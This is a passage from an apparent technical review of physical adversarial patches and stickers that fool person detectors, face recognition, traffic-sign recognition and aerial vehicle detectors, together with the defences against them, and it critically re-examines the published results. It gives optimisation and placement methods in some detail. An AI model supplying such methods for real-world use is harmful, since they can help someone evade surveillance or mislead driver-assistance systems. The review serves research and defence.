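where $\sigma$ sets the size of the random changes. Directions that gave a high loss get more weight, and the software moves $z$ the other way. It keeps each number in $z$ between −10 and 10, and a separate classifier steers the picture towards a recognisable category.

The table gives the average precision for people on INRIA, a standard set of pedestrian photographs.

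| Detector | No attack | GAN patch, black-box | GAN patch, white-box | Thys and colleagues, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0% | 23.2% | 16.9% | 8.4% |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0% | 16.3% | 14.5% | 11.3% |
| YOLOv5s | 94.0% | 28.6% | 36.1% | 25.6% |
| SSD-L | 72.4% | 37.2% | 35.9% | 43.7% |
| L-DETR | 95.4% | 57.3% | 86.6% | 85.9% |

Lapid and colleagues' attack beat only one of the two white-box methods on each of YOLOv5s and SSD-L, although they write that it beat both. It did beat both on the transformer L-DETR, where the white-box attacks achieved very little. The researchers ran those attacks with default settings, so poor tuning may explain this result.

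Patches transferred unevenly between models. Those made on the other four models left L-DETR with an average precision of 76.7% to 80.2%, while the patch made on L-DETR lowered the others' average precision to between 44.1% and 56.0%. The study included no physical test.

GAN search is still in use. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) applied it to a YOLOv5 detector that they had trained on German traffic signs pasted onto backgrounds recorded by the vehicle platform they planned to test.

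### Searching a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures and can turn pure noise into a new image. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, used Stable Diffusion, which also follows a written prompt, to make patches. They first generated a picture from a prompt such as "A high quality photo of a Pomeranian, clean background". In each round of the attack, they then added noise to the current patch $x_0$:

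$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the picture remains. The model removed the noise in three steps, guided by the same prompt. The software then pasted the denoised patch onto images of pedestrians, ran the detector and backpropagated through the denoising steps to adjust $x_0$. The repeated denoising counters the attack's tendency to move the patch away from pictures that fit the prompt.

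The method worked best with noise at about half the maximum level. With too little noise, the results resembled those of the GAN search, and with too much, the gradient faded and the attack no longer affected the picture. Dropping the prompt after the first picture made the patch look unnatural but hardly strengthened it, lowering mAP on YOLOv4-tiny only from 8.45% to 8.21%.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, trained a diffusion model on about 5,000 cat photographs and optimised the noise it starts from. A penalty keeps the mean and variance of this noise close to the values the model is designed for. In a physical test, people held printed boards 2 to 3 metres from a phone camera, and the attack success rate indoors was 75%.

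The detector also labelled the printed patch "cat". Chen and colleagues count this as a success, because people recognised earlier dog patches as dogs but detectors did not. The label could also help a defender, because a cat at chest height is an unusual detection for a security camera.

### Similarity and creases

A generator can produce only the pictures in its range. The Dynamic Adversarial Patch of Guesmi's group has no generator and adjusts the pixels directly. An extra loss term keeps the patch $P$ close to a chosen picture $N$, usually of a dog:

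$$L_{\text{sim}}=-\left(\frac{\sum P_{i,j}N_{i,j}}{\sqrt{\sum P_{i,j}^2}\sqrt{\sum N_{i,j}^2}}\right)^2$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two pictures match apart from overall brightness. Squaring it slows the early improvement in similarity, which otherwise dominated the optimisation. Removing the similarity term lowered YOLOv3-tiny's mAP from 6.54% to 2.54% but produced a conspicuous, noisy pattern.

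The choice of picture mattered more. A dog patch lowered YOLOv3-tiny's mAP to 6.54%, a bicycle patch to 18.43% and a cat patch to only 42.67%. An attacker who needs a particular design may therefore end up with a much less effective patch than the best published example suggests.

The method also simulates creases in cloth by shifting pixels along a random line, multiplying each pixel's movement by

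$$m=1-\frac{q^2}{w^2+h^2}$$

where $q$ is the pixel's distance from the line, and $w$ and $h$ are the patch's width and height. Pixels on the line move farthest. If the line runs through the centre, though, even the corners move at least three quarters as far, so one such crease mostly shifts the pattern and bends it only a little.

When the researchers added creases and other distortions to the test images, YOLOv3-tiny's mAP rose from 6.54% to 15.44% for the dynamic patch and from 10.02% to 69.20% for the GAN patch. The comparison favours the dynamic patch because they had optimised it with these distortions. When they also included noise, rotation and creases in the GAN search, the detector's mAP for the GAN patch was between 21.53% and 29.82%.

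Patch size also affects the comparison. The 6.54% comes from a patch scaled to 0.6 of the person's box, while Guesmi and colleagues say a scale of 0.5 matches the GAN study. At 0.5, the dynamic patch's mAP was 15.44%, which would make it weaker than the GAN patch without creases. But 15.44% is also the published result for the crease test, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

For the physical test, one person wore each patch on a T-shirt about 3 metres from the camera. The abstract gives a success rate of 65%. The paper's higher figure of 92.01% is a different measure, which the text describes as the share of missed detections caused by the patch.

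### The cost of looking natural

Lin and colleagues compared several patches on the same nine detectors. As in the tests by Thys and colleagues, the reference boxes came from the detectors themselves, so mAP without a patch is 100%.

| Patch | Optimised on | Mean mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues, unrestricted | YOLOv2 | 19.86% |
| Diffusion patch | All nine detectors | 32.35% |
| GAN patch | YOLOv4-tiny | 36.99% |
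| Diffusion patch | YOLOv4-tiny | 38.35% |
| Diffusion patch | YOLOv2 | 41.18% |
| Diffusion patch | YOLOv4 | 55.28% |
| Generated picture, not optimised | None | 66.21% |
| Random noise | None | 72.78% |

The diffusion patches made on the other six detectors averaged between 38.88% and 45.16%.

For patches made on YOLOv2, the natural-looking patch was about 21 points weaker than the unrestricted one (41.18% compared with 19.86%). For patches made on YOLOv4-tiny, the GAN and diffusion methods were almost equally strong. Lin and colleagues say that their patches attack better than the GAN patch, but on this average only the one optimised on all nine detectors did. Those nine included every test model, yet the patch was still about 12 points weaker than the unrestricted one.

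The unoptimised generated picture, a size-matched control, lowered mAP by about 34 points, more than half the drop caused by either patch made on YOLOv4-tiny. The patch made on YOLOv4 barely transferred to the other eight detectors, where mAP averaged 60.4%, compared with 66.5% for the control.

The unrestricted patch's average of 19.86% is somewhat doubtful because four of the nine scores behind it also appear in the comparisons by Guesmi's group and by Chen and colleagues, alongside patches made separately for each detector. If Thys's patch was also made separately for each of those four detectors, the average includes more white-box results than the table suggests, and looking natural reduces a patch's effectiveness less than it appears to.

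A natural appearance also lowered the success rate of CamoShift, the visible-thermal attack, by about nine percentage points. The strongest natural patch today is hard to identify because a major 2025 defence benchmark still used the 2021 GAN patch and the 2023 diffusion patch as its main natural examples.

### How people judged the patches

Three of these studies asked people to rate the patches.

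| Study | Raters | Task | Comparison images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 114 | Label each patch natural or unnatural | Earlier patches and a real photograph |
| Lapid and colleagues | 40 | Rate naturalness from 1 to 7 | Three GAN patches and three by Thys and colleagues |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 in each of two surveys | Score naturalness out of 100 | Four earlier kinds of patch, then three real cat pictures |

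In Lin and colleagues' survey, 69.29% of raters called the diffusion patch natural, compared with 14.03% for the GAN patch and 2.63% for the patch by Thys and colleagues. These shares equal 79, 16 and 3 votes out of 114, so each method was probably represented by a single image. When raters chose between diffusion and GAN patches made on the same detector, an average of 80.8% preferred the diffusion patch.

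The same survey included a patch by Tan and colleagues, who designed their cartoon patterns to look legitimate on clothing. It scored 0.01%, which presumably means that nobody called it natural. Before voting, the raters saw examples of what the researchers considered naturalistic patches. They may have judged how much each picture resembled a photograph, when the practical question was whether it would look odd on a shirt.

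Lapid and colleagues asked raters to judge how natural each patch looked, defining naturalness as "how authentic the image appears". Their own patches averaged 72.3%, the GAN patches 59.6% and those by Thys and colleagues 14.6%. However, the three GAN patches scored 25%, 54% and 100%, so the choice of image affected the score more than the choice between the two natural-looking methods. One patch scored exactly 0% and another exactly 100%, which suggests that the researchers rescaled the ratings so that the lowest became 0% and the highest 100%. If so, the 72.3% average only shows how natural their patches looked relative to the others in this set.

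Chen and colleagues report a score of 87.3% for their cat patch. They mixed three patches with three real cat pictures, which made the comparison useful because the patches and pictures had the same subject.

These surveys all asked raters to look at the patches and judge them, so none tested whether people would notice the patch on someone walking past. A better test would show people a street scene for a few seconds, without mentioning patches, and then ask what they remembered. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023) comes closer by using records of where people look to help train a model that rates how natural an attack looks. It treats the attack as a kind of image distortion.

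### Do natural patches escape automatic detection?

Many defences search the image for a patch and erase it before the main detector runs. Developers have often trained these defences on noisy, colourful patches, so they may miss a patch that looks like an ordinary picture of a dog.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, built a defence for natural patches. They turned YOLOv5 into a detector with one class, "patch", and trained it on a set of 9,266 images with 25 patches, 15 of them natural. They assumed that the harmful part of a patch lies mainly in its fine detail, so they also trained on a sharpened copy of each image:

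$$\tilde{x}=x-\nabla^2x$$

The term $\nabla^2x$ measures how each pixel differs from its neighbours. An extra loss encourages the network to extract similar features from $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, which is meant to make it respond to the attack pattern whatever the picture shows. When the detector is in use, another step blurs areas with a lot of natural detail.

NAPGuard detected natural patches with an average precision of 91.00%, compared with about 53% for the same YOLOv5 without the two additions. The sharpened copies and extra loss provided nearly all the gain, and blurring alone added about one point. Two older defences, SAC and PatchZero, scored 0% on natural patches, but Wu and colleagues had trained NAPGuard on the new images and had not retrained these two.

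*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested on 11 detectors whether defences that locate patches also help the detector find the person. NAPGuard located patches most accurately overall, but detectors found people more accurately with NutNet, which masks areas that a network trained on clean images cannot reproduce well. The table gives average precision for people, which was 92.70% on clean images without a defence.

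| Defence | Thys and colleagues' patch | GAN patch | Diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.89% | 73.48% | 71.23% |
| SAC | 52.37% | 73.47% | 71.42% |
| NAPGuard | 74.36% | 81.26% | 74.01% |
| NutNet | 72.32% | 80.50% | 81.32% |
| PAD | 68.36% | 83.15% | 84.59% |

The benchmark's conclusion that natural patches are harder to defend against is based on how many points each defence restored, but a weaker attack leaves fewer points to restore. The diffusion patch had removed about 21 points, of which NAPGuard recovered 13% and PAD 62%. The patch by Thys and colleagues had removed about 59 points, of which NAPGuard recovered 69% and PAD 59%. NAPGuard was therefore largely ineffective against the diffusion patch, but PAD, which looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings, was not. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, though, and in physical tests it sometimes mistook people for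 patches.

These natural patches were also surprisingly weak in the benchmark, but in Lin and colleagues' own tests, a diffusion patch lowered mAP to about 21% on average on the detector it was made for. The two studies generated and scored the patches differently, so the benchmark may understate the threat. Lin and colleagues also tested the SAC defence on YOLOv2. It raised mAP from 2.68% to 24.53% against the patch by Thys and colleagues. Against the diffusion patch, which was the weaker attack without SAC, mAP with SAC was only 11.62%.

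The studies disagree about why natural patches evade defences. Wu and colleagues argue that the patches' fine detail resembles that of their surroundings. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a benchmark study, found little difference in fine detail between natural and other patches, and suggests instead that natural patches are unlike the examples the defences learned from. As evidence, it cites an unnatural texture made on YOLOv2 that also differed from the other patches and got past NAPGuard.

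Retraining NAPGuard on a more varied set raised average precision for people from 71.37% to 85.71% against the diffusion patch. But the new training set included diffusion patches, so the result doesn't show that the defence would catch a new kind of natural patch. The retrained defence also improved by about 21 points against two clothing attacks that the researchers had left out of training, but neither was designed to look natural.

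*DisPatch* (2025) uses a diffusion model to disarm patches, and its tests include natural patches made separately for YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and the transformer DETR. *PBCAT* (2025) uses adversarial training, which does not depend on recognising a patch as unusual. In tests where the attacker could adapt to the defence, a Faster R-CNN trained with PBCAT kept an average precision of 60.2% against one adversarial clothing texture and 56.4% against another.

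## Ordinary stickers whose position does the work

Naturalistic patches imitate ordinary pictures, but an attacker can also use a real one, such as a shop-bought cartoon sticker, and optimise only its position and rotation. Wei, Guo and Yu developed this idea for face recognition in *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) and then applied it to clothing searches and road signs.

### Searching for a place

If $x$ is a photograph, $s$ the sticker and $M$ a mask that is 1 where the sticker lies and 0 elsewhere, the altered picture is

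$$x'=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot s$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A conventional attack fixes $M$ and optimises the colours in $s$. Wei and colleagues keep $s$ as it is and search for $M$.

Ordinary stickers avoid the colour errors of printing because the attacker prints nothing. Wei and colleagues therefore left out expectation over transformation and the printability and smoothness terms.

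The attacker doesn't need gradients either. They only have to find the sticker's position and angle, and trial and error can handle so few variables. Gradients would also be awkward to use, because the sticker must not cover the eyes or mouth, which leaves gaps in the range of allowed positions.

Wei and colleagues first tested one sticker against the face recognition model FaceNet, trying every allowed position on 2,000 face photographs. On about 97% of the faces where the sticker worked in at least one position, the successful positions formed clusters. A small placement error is therefore unlikely to ruin the attack, and a position that nearly works is a good place to look for a better one.

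The search uses this clustering. It begins with 120 random placements. For each one, the software bends the sticker to fit a 3D model of the face, pastes it into the photograph and runs the recognition model on the result to get its probabilities. It then generates some new placements by adding half the difference between two other placements to the best one so far, which keeps the search broad. The rest are eight neighbouring positions around each good placement. A new placement replaces an old one if it scores better.

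At first, the search tries to lower the correct person's probability. Once the runner-up is close behind, it also tries to raise the runner-up's probability. It stops at the first success or after 30 rounds.

### Faces, clothes and road signs

The table shows how often one sticker made each model name the wrong person in edited photographs. The models had identified all 1,000 faces correctly without it.

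| Model | Standard evolutionary search | Full search | Every position, at 30 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 29.03% | 76.26% | 79.52% |
| SphereFace | 21.88% | 64.08% | 67.31% |
| CosFace | 31.83% | 69.82% | 73.89% |

The full search's success rate came within about four percentage points of that from trying every placement, and it needed roughly 500 to 600 queries per success instead of more than 11,000. The last column also shows a limit of the method, since on at least a fifth of the faces this sticker did not work in any placement.

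Success still depended on the picture on the sticker, ranging from 42.74% to 64.08% across three stickers on SphereFace. Getting a face misidentified as a specific other person was harder, with success rates of 29.50% to 51.11%, even though the target was always the model's second-ranked match for that face.

Wei and colleagues also fooled a commercial face recognition service on 39% to 46% of photographs. They queried the service during their search, so the attack was black-box, but the result is not evidence that it transfers between models.

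The physical test results cover nine people who turned their heads while wearing a sticker. The models misidentified them in 82.29% to 98.46% of video frames. When the search did not account for the curve of the face, the rates fell to between 33.33% and 59.78%. The higher rates exceed those for edited photographs, probably because the researchers filmed people for whom the search had already found a working position.

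Retraining offered little protection. It lowered the attack's success rate by 16 to 19 percentage points when the models had trained on the same sticker, but by only 2 to 3 points when they had trained on a different one, and an attacker can easily buy another sticker.

In the clothing test, a system searched a shop's photographs for the garment in a picture. With a sticker on the garment, the right item came first in 6.8% of searches, down from 64.2%. For road signs, Wei and colleagues trained a YOLO detector on Chinese street scenes. The sticker lowered its mAP from 0.82 to 0.23, and the detector missed or mislabelled 83.5% of the signs. They also put stickers on two real signs and photographed them from about 1 and 3 metres away, but they give no success rate for these photographs. A car has to read a sign from much farther away.

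### Stickers with an optimised pattern

An earlier attack on road signs looks similar, but it optimised the stickers' pattern as well as their position. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white strips on a stop sign so that a classifier would label it a speed limit sign. With white-box access to the classifier, they first ran an optimisation that could alter the whole sign but penalised every change, which concentrated the changes in the most vulnerable areas. They then placed the stickers in those areas and optimised again, using real photographs from different distances and angles as well as artificial changes.

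The researchers tested two small CNNs they had built, one trained mainly on American signs and the other mainly on German ones. The stickers made the first classifier output the chosen speed limit from all 15 fixed viewpoints, and the second from 12 of them. When the researchers drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, the stickers worked in 84.8% of the sampled frames on the first classifier and 87.5% on the second. Clean signs were classified correctly, but the researchers did not test plain stickers of the same size.

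The researchers had also cropped each photograph by hand. With less careful cropping, the success rate fell to 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second. Unlike these classifiers, a detector has to locate the sign in the image. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a reply in which Lu and colleagues found that these stickers did not fool the detectors of the time. Eykholt's group later adapted the method to detectors.

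The stickers are still a standard test for defences. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a training method that ties a model's image features to written descriptions of signs. The tests cover these stickers, shadows and natural light. Each of the nine other defences in the comparison made performance worse in at least one setting.

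*Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) presents FaceAdv, an attack in which a trained generator designs three small stickers for the brow, nose and cheek folds. FaceAdv also needs white-box access. "Dodging" means that the model identifies the wearer as anyone else, and "impersonation" means that it identifies the wearer as a chosen person.

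| Model | Dodging, edited images | Dodging, physical | Impersonation, edited images | Impersonation, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 84.00% | 75.00% | 63.17% | 4.17% |
| CosFace | 100.00% | 100.00% | 88.67% | 29.17% |
| FaceNet | 100.00% | 100.00% | 94.50% | 54.17% |

Shen and colleagues describe ten volunteers and 110 video frames for each. But the rates in their physical test match whole-number counts out of 8 for dodging and out of 24 for impersonation, so they may come from far fewer trials than there were frames.

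Printing hardly affected dodging but made impersonation much less successful. Wei and colleagues give no physical success rate for impersonation, so it is unclear whether real stickers would avoid this drop in success.

### One place on every sign

Wei's search finds a new position for each picture. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) instead looked for one position that would work on every sign, using only plain black or white rectangles. They overlaid the outlines of the signs to find the area they all shared, then tried each rectangle throughout that area. They chose the placement that gave the wrong labels the highest average confidence.

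They tested one classifier, LISA-CNN, on three Street View pictures: a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign. A single black sticker fooled it on all three, as did three of the four two-sticker arrangements. One or two white stickers fooled it on the stop and merge signs but not on the yield sign.

"Universal" overstates this result. The researchers searched for the position on the same three pictures they used to report success, so the study doesn't show that the position would work on a fourth sign, or even on another photograph of the same stop sign. They did not try another classifier or put a sticker on a real sign.

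The stickers were also large. The best black one measured 40% of the sign's size in one direction and 50% in the other, and confidence in the wrong labels rose as black stickers grew. Etim and Szefer attribute this to larger stickers hiding more of the sign. But the effect of white stickers peaked at a medium size and then declined, so the amount of sign covered can't be the whole explanation. The study has no size-matched control, such as the same rectangle at random positions.

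### Tests on commercial cars

A sticker that fools a research model may not work on a real car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recognition system, but for years such tests covered one vehicle at a time. Wang, Xie and colleagues then tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024).

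They reproduced three attacks that hide a sign: the detector version of Eykholt's stickers, called RP2, and two later methods, SIB and FTE. They optimised each on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and drove the cars past the printed results on an empty rooftop car park. Two cars could display stop signs and three could display speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, source detector, car and sign.

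Only two of the 30 combinations worked. RP2 stickers made on Faster R-CNN and SIB stickers made on YOLOv5 each hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The other 28 combinations failed every time. Three failures are enough to rule out a reliable attack, but those combinations might still work occasionally.

Success on research models did not reliably predict success on cars. In the original papers, FTE transferred to other models 89.8% of the time and RP2 only 18.9%. Yet FTE failed on every car tested, although its inventors had fooled a commercial vehicle with it.

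Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory is one reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car must therefore work throughout the approach, while a poster meant to make the car detect a nonexistent sign has to work only once.

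Suppose the approach contains $m$ periods, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If an attack succeeds in each period with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^m,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-p)^m$$

With $p=0.5$ and $m=5$, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and a false sign appears 96.9% of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to white-box tests at different distances, RP2's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1% and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%.

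These corrected rates may be too low. A sticker that works at 20 metres probably has a better than average chance of working at 15 metres too, so the periods are not really independent.

The slow driving also gave the cars more time to detect the sign. They approached at 5 miles per hour from about 50 metres away, which takes about 22 seconds, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour. By the same formula, a sticker that hides the sign in 95% of one-second periods would succeed about 32% of the time in the slow test and 81% at 30 miles per hour.

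Memory also can't explain all the results, because every attack failed on the one car without it, and the car that missed the stop signs did have memory.

A later test fits the difference between hiding and appearing. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model to make posters that detectors recognise as signs. Two commercial systems displayed a false 5 km/h limit or "children crossing" sign in 97% of drives, which probably means a single failure, given ten drives per scenario. The researchers had optimised the posters on public detectors, so the attack transferred to commercial products.

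The posters are not ordinary pictures, and part of their success may come from resembling signs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the image contained a real sign. But resemblance alone was not enough. When Ma and colleagues removed the detector's score from the optimisation, the success rate for stop signs in edited images fell from about 82% to 0.9%.

Position remains important in newer attacks. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used simulation to choose the best place for a near-infrared display invisible to people. They report high success rates in real-world tests on 12 machine learning models and two signs, at distances of up to 20 metres.

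### Attack or ordinary fragility?

Stickers, snow and leaves also end up on road signs by accident. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists blur, bad weather and glare among the problems recognition systems still have without an attacker. A model that misreads a sign because of a plain rectangle may just be bad at reading partly covered signs.

The best guide is how many other positions would have worked. If a sticker fools the model almost anywhere, the model has an ordinary fragility and searching for a position adds little. If the sticker works in only a few places, one that lands there by accident will seldom be the cause of an error. The faces in Wei's study seem closer to the second case, since trying every position took over 11,000 queries on average to reach the first success.

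Etim and Szefer's black rectangle is harder to categorise because they don't report how many positions worked. The classifier labelled all three signs "pedestrian crossing", so the rectangle may have resembled the black figure on American pedestrian signs as well as hiding part of each sign. Repeating the test with a rectangle in the sign's own background colour would help to separate the two effects.

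The same weakness can be a small safety problem and a serious security problem. Suppose a sticker fools a model at 1% of positions. A sticker placed at random will cause an error one time in a hundred, but an attacker who can test 300 random positions on a copy of the model has a 95% chance of finding one that works. Training on partly covered signs might halve the share of bad positions, and with it the number of accidental errors, but the attacker could get back to a 95% chance by testing 600 positions.

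## Camouflage against detectors that look down from the air

A patch on a vehicle's roof has to work with far fewer pixels than a sticker on a road sign, because a drone or satellite may never see the vehicle from nearby, while a car gets closer to the sign as it drives towards it. Researchers have designed patches for overhead cameras since about 2020, mostly to hide aircraft and cars, but few have printed them, and those who did got conflicting results.

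### What changes from above

The ground sample distance is the length on the ground that one pixel covers. For a camera pointing straight down, it is

$$g=\frac{qH}{f}$$

where $q$ is the width of one pixel on the sensor, $H$ the camera's height and $f$ the focal length. An object of length $L$ is then $L/g$ pixels long.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used satellite images with a ground sample distance of 30 centimetres per pixel. At that resolution, a car 4.5 metres long is 15 pixels long, and a poster of 1.2 by 0.8 metres on its roof covers about 4 by 3 pixels. The attacker may have designed the poster with tens of thousands of pixels, but the camera averages them into about a dozen, so fine texture disappears and only broad areas of colour are left.

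The target's apparent size also varies much more than in most ground-level tests. *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* used drone pictures taken from heights of 25 to 120 metres. Since $g$ grows with height, the same car appears 4.8 times longer in the lowest pictures than in the highest.

Overhead images can also be crowded. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) used VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs with a median of 43 labelled objects per image and a maximum of 914. Half the objects are less than about 34 pixels across. *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (2023) notes that objects in aerial images are sparse overall but dense in places, such as car parks. Patches on neighbouring cars in these places can interfere with one another.

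Haze is another problem, especially for satellites. A common approximation for the brightness that reaches the camera is

$$I=tJ+(1-t)A$$

where $J$ is the brightness of the surface, $A$ that of the haze and $t$ the share of light that gets through. If $t$ is 0.6, a difference of 100 brightness levels between two parts of a patch shrinks to 60.

The overhead view also helps the attacker in one respect, because a car's roof is fairly flat and faces the camera. A patch on the roof therefore suffers less from slanted views than one on a person's shirt.

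### Hiding from people, hiding from software and covering up

A camouflage net covers most of an object, so neither a person nor a detector has much left to recognise. Paint that matches the ground doesn't cover the object, but it makes the object harder for people to see. An adversarial patch leaves most of the object visible and may attract a person's attention, because it is designed only to make the detector fail.

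*Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) explains why fooling the software may be enough to hide a plane. Drones collect more pictures than people can look through, so a detector selects the ones worth checking and sends them to an operator. If the detector misses a plane, the operator may never see the picture. Camouflage nets are also hard to spread quickly over something as large as a plane, and its outline may still show.

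The argument depends on the operator seeing only what the detector selects. Someone who watches the live video, or checks a sample of the rejected pictures, could easily notice a bright square on a fuselage.

### Patches on aircraft

Adhikari and den Hollander's group adapted the method Thys and colleagues used to hide people. They attacked YOLOv2 on 850 test images of aircraft from DOTA, a collection of satellite and aerial pictures. Planes seen from above can face any direction, so the group rotated the patches through a full circle during optimisation, which produced mostly circular patterns.

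The table gives the average precision for aircraft, which again starts at 100% by construction.

| Patch | Area compared with the plane's box | Random noise | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the plane | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the plane | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the plane | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large patch almost eliminated correct detections, but a square of noise the same size had about half the effect. Average precision stayed higher with the small patch, but its pattern contributed more to the drop, at 56 percentage points compared with 47 for the large patch. Two even smaller patches were no more effective than a single small patch. A less colourful version was much less effective.

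The attacker also has to design the patch for the right size. When the researchers shrank the large patch to the small patch's size, its pattern lowered average precision by only 23.6 points more than noise did.

Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, object that these patches were too large to fit within the outline of a real aircraft. They are right about the large one. On an airliner with a length and wingspan of about 36 metres, it would be about 7 metres across, but the fuselage is about 4 metres wide. The small patch, at 3.6 metres across, would just fit, but it would have to bend around the fuselage. Adhikari and colleagues did not print either patch.

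Wise and Plested wanted a patch that people would also overlook. Their method alternates between updates that make the detector's output worse and updates that bring the patch's colours closer to those of the surface it covers. On five photographs, the patches lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP for aircraft from 99.99% to 6.71%. Patches with no colour limit lowered it to 7.27%, and plain white or black squares to about 69%.

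"Imperceptible" overstates the result. The patches' colour distance from the original surface was only 34% lower than that of the unrestricted patches, and the study did not test whether people could see them. In a shorter run with more frequent colour updates, the distance fell by about 80%, but the mAP recovered to 67.56%, about the same as with a white square. The study also fitted a new patch to each photograph. The photographs came from a general collection that includes planes in flight, so they are a poor guide to the view from a drone.

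Some digital results from the same period look much stronger. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports that average precision fell by up to 87.86% with white-box access and up to 85.48% with black-box access. Its physical experiments used scaled-down scenes.

### Patches on and around cars

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed patches for real cars to attack a YOLOv3 detector they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. They photographed the cars on a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

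They tried a single sheet of about one square metre on the car's roof. They also tried three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, so that a driver could park between them. The strips have nearly twice the area of the roof sheet, but each would be little more than one pixel wide at a ground sample distance of 15 centimetres.

The optimisation lowered the highest objectness score in each picture. Du and colleagues measured the result as the average objectness reduction rate:

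$$\text{AORR}=\text{average of}\;\frac{s-s'}{s}$$

where $s$ is a car's objectness score without the patch and $s'$ its score with the patch. This is not an attack success rate. If a car's score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the reduction is 33%, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still reports the car.

In edited images of the street, the roof patch reduced objectness by 71.2% and the strips by 81.4%. Random patterns in the same places reduced it by 29.0% and 22.0%.

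The researchers could not photograph the same scene with and without a printed patch under identical conditions, so they divided the average score in video with the patch by the average score in video without it. The table shows this ratio, which is the fraction of the original score that remained.

| Place | Car | Conditions | Roof patch | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | Grey | Still, sun | 25.1% | 42.9% |
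| Side street | White | Still, sun | 28.5% | 74.8% |
| Side street | Grey | Still, shade | 25.5% | Not reported |
| Side street | White | Still, shade | 19.7% | Not reported |
| Side street | Grey | Moving | 34.3% | Not reported |
| Side street | White | Moving | 28.6% | Not reported |
| Car park | Grey | Still, sun | 50.9% | Not reported |
| Car park | White | Still, sun | 74.6% | Not reported |
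| Car park | Blue | Still, shade | 20.8% | Not reported |

This time the roof patch did better than the strips in both direct comparisons, reversing the earlier order. But two cars on one street are a small sample, and the roof patch did no better on the white car in the car park than the strips did on the street.

The physical test did not include a printed random patch for comparison, which matters most for the car park results. In edited images of the car park, a random roof pattern reduced objectness by 51.3%. The printed optimised patch reduced it by 49.1% on the grey car and 25.4% on the white one. The two measures are calculated slightly differently, but these results are no evidence that the optimised pattern worked better than a random one would have. The blue car's score fell much further, although it started lower than the others'. On the street, every roof result was well above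 the 29.0% reduction from random patterns, so the evidence of a real effect is much stronger there.

### What the 2026 study adds

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) appears to be a new comparison of the same designs. Woo and Lee optimised new patches for YOLOv3, added a version with strips on only two sides of the car, and reported mAP as well as objectness. The table gives their results for edited images of the side street, where the mAP was 56.22% without a patch.

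| Patch | Objectness reduction, random | Objectness reduction, optimised | mAP, random | mAP, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 29.06% | 72.59% | 20.01% | 5.98% |
| Three strips around the car | 20.65% | 85.51% | 27.28% | 7.46% |
| Two strips beside the car | 15.66% | 67.43% | 39.65% | 10.85% |

Woo and Lee conclude that the three strips are the strongest design in edited images. This is true when measured by objectness, but the roof patch has the lower mAP.

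They also write that most of the loss in detection performance comes from the optimised patterns, rather than from covering or placement. Their own mAP results contradict this for two of the three designs. A random roof patch lowered mAP by 36 points and an optimised one by 50, so 72% of the drop came from having any patch on the roof. The share was 59% for three strips and 37% for two, so the pattern accounted for most of the drop only in the two-strip design.

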